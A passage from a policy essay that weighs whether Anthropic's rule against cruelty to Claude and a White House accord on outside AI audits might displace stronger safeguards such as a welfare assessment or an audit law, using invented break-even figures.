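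Timing can also wrongly suggest that one measure displaced another. Warner tried and failed to pass his bill on the day the companies signed the White House accord, but two weeks earlier, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had already described the chance to act before the midterm elections as essentially gone.

Claims that a pledge is working need the same scrutiny. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. If it had done so a week later, people might have credited the accord.

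### Assessing the rule against cruelty to Claude

Anthropic's rule is cheap, easy to rewrite and hard for outsiders to check. Even if Claude can suffer, the rule probably prevents only a little of that suffering.

The safeguard most worth protecting here is an independent assessment of Claude's welfare, because it would help show whether expensive limits on training are justified. Suppose the rule is worth 0.1 and the assessment 20 (both numbers are invented). The rule is then worth adopting only if it lowers the chance of the assessment by less than half a percentage point. No feasible experiment could detect such a small change, so the judgment has to rest on how the rule might make the assessment less likely.

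The rule looks unlikely to displace a stronger safeguard by any of these routes. It took little staff time to write. Few people were asking for laws to protect AI systems, so the rule could not reduce that demand by much. Executives might feel that they have done their share, but the larger experiments on moral licensing give little reason to expect this. The rule might make an assessment slightly more likely by drawing attention to the subject.

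The rule is a bigger threat to safety testing, because its exemption for research isn't in the policy itself. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. With so many bans, some mistakes are inevitable, and Anthropic could easily ban a tester who is sending Claude abuse for a good reason.

Anthropic should keep the rule but write the research exemption into the policy. Its half-yearly enforcement figures should also show how many warnings and suspensions it issued for cruelty and how many conversations Claude ended. The figures for July to December 2026 will be the first to cover the rule. The cruelty figures need a separate line, because even 1,000 suspensions would equal less than 0.01% of the number of bans in the previous half-year.

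Anthropic could also say plainly that the rule does not affect training, and promise to decide by 12 November 2027 whether to allow an independent assessment. Its head of welfare research could make a recommendation, and the board could publish its answer. Publishing the rule's cost would add little, since it is obviously small. An expiry date would be unwise, because people might take the end of the rule as permission to be cruel.

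Evidence that Anthropic was using the rule to avoid a stronger safeguard would change this assessment. For example, the company might cite Claude's welfare to turn away an assessor, or answer questions about training by pointing to the ban. Critics would then have to check whether the company had refused similar requests before the rule existed.

### Assessing the accord's auditors and board committees

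The accord, which nobody enforces, is harder to assess because it allows an outside audit to be either thorough or almost worthless. A thorough audit would take up a company's staff time and require it to give up some control over its secrets.

The stronger safeguard would be a law requiring independent audits with published findings, enforced by an agency that can block a release. People were asking for much of this before the signing. In mid-September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to require independent audits, and the Senate draft that Stan described would have let the government block unsafe models.

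Suppose that auditors find half of a company's serious safety flaws, and that the board forces managers to fix a fifth of those. If managers would otherwise have ignored all the flaws, the audits remove 10 percent of the harm. If the auditors find only a tenth of the flaws and the board acts on a tenth of those, they remove 1 percent. Suppose also that the law would remove 40 percent and that, without the accord, it would have had a 20 percent chance of passing within three years. With these invented figures, the results are:

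| | Thorough audits | Narrow audits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 10% | 1% |
| Break-even fall in the law's chance | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| Share of the original 20 percent chance | More than all of it | One eighth |

Thorough audits would be worth having even if the accord ended any chance of the law passing, but narrow audits would do net harm if the accord reduced that chance by more than an eighth. Finding out what the auditors may examine would therefore help more than another opinion survey.

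A loss of an eighth is plausible, given how far officials' support for strict rules fell in Malhotra's experiments. But the Senate talks had stalled before the signing. Cruz told Everett and Gold that a committee could take up the bill he was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, only between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If the bill stalls again, it will matter whether senators who wanted it in September cite the accord as their reason for waiting.

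The accord could also use up scarce auditors. All six companies have to hire one at the same time, and few organisations can examine the most advanced models. If the companies hire people who would otherwise have tested models for a government, the public may lose findings it would have seen. An auditor that hopes for another contract also has a reason to be lenient. But steady demand could lead to new auditing firms, which would make a later law easier to carry out.

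Signing the accord is reasonable for a company that intends to commission a thorough audit. A law can operate alongside the accord, so the accord is a poor reason for a senator to drop a bill, especially before anyone knows what the auditors will be allowed to see.

The companies could improve the accord without renegotiating it. When they name their auditors, they could publish the terms of the contracts, including which models each auditor may examine and who can dismiss it. They could also promise to finish the first audits by 30 June 2027, publish summaries and disclose any release an auditor advised against. These promises would expose them to criticism and perhaps lawsuits, so the more reluctant signatories might refuse.

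The government could name someone to track whether companies meet the accord's deadlines. Stan notes that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed them. Clayton could announce which companies met each deadline and what they spent on their audits. The task force could also replace the accord's vague remark about future laws with a date for either recommending a law or explaining why none is needed. If the accord expired on 29 September 2028, two years after the signing, the government and the companies would have to choose openly between a law, a new accord and no agreement. Some companies might then stop their audits, so Congress would need to start work on a replacement well before that date.

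If a company cites its new auditor when it lobbies against mandatory audits, that is some evidence that the accord is displacing a law. The evidence is weak if the company was already lobbying against such audits before September 2026.
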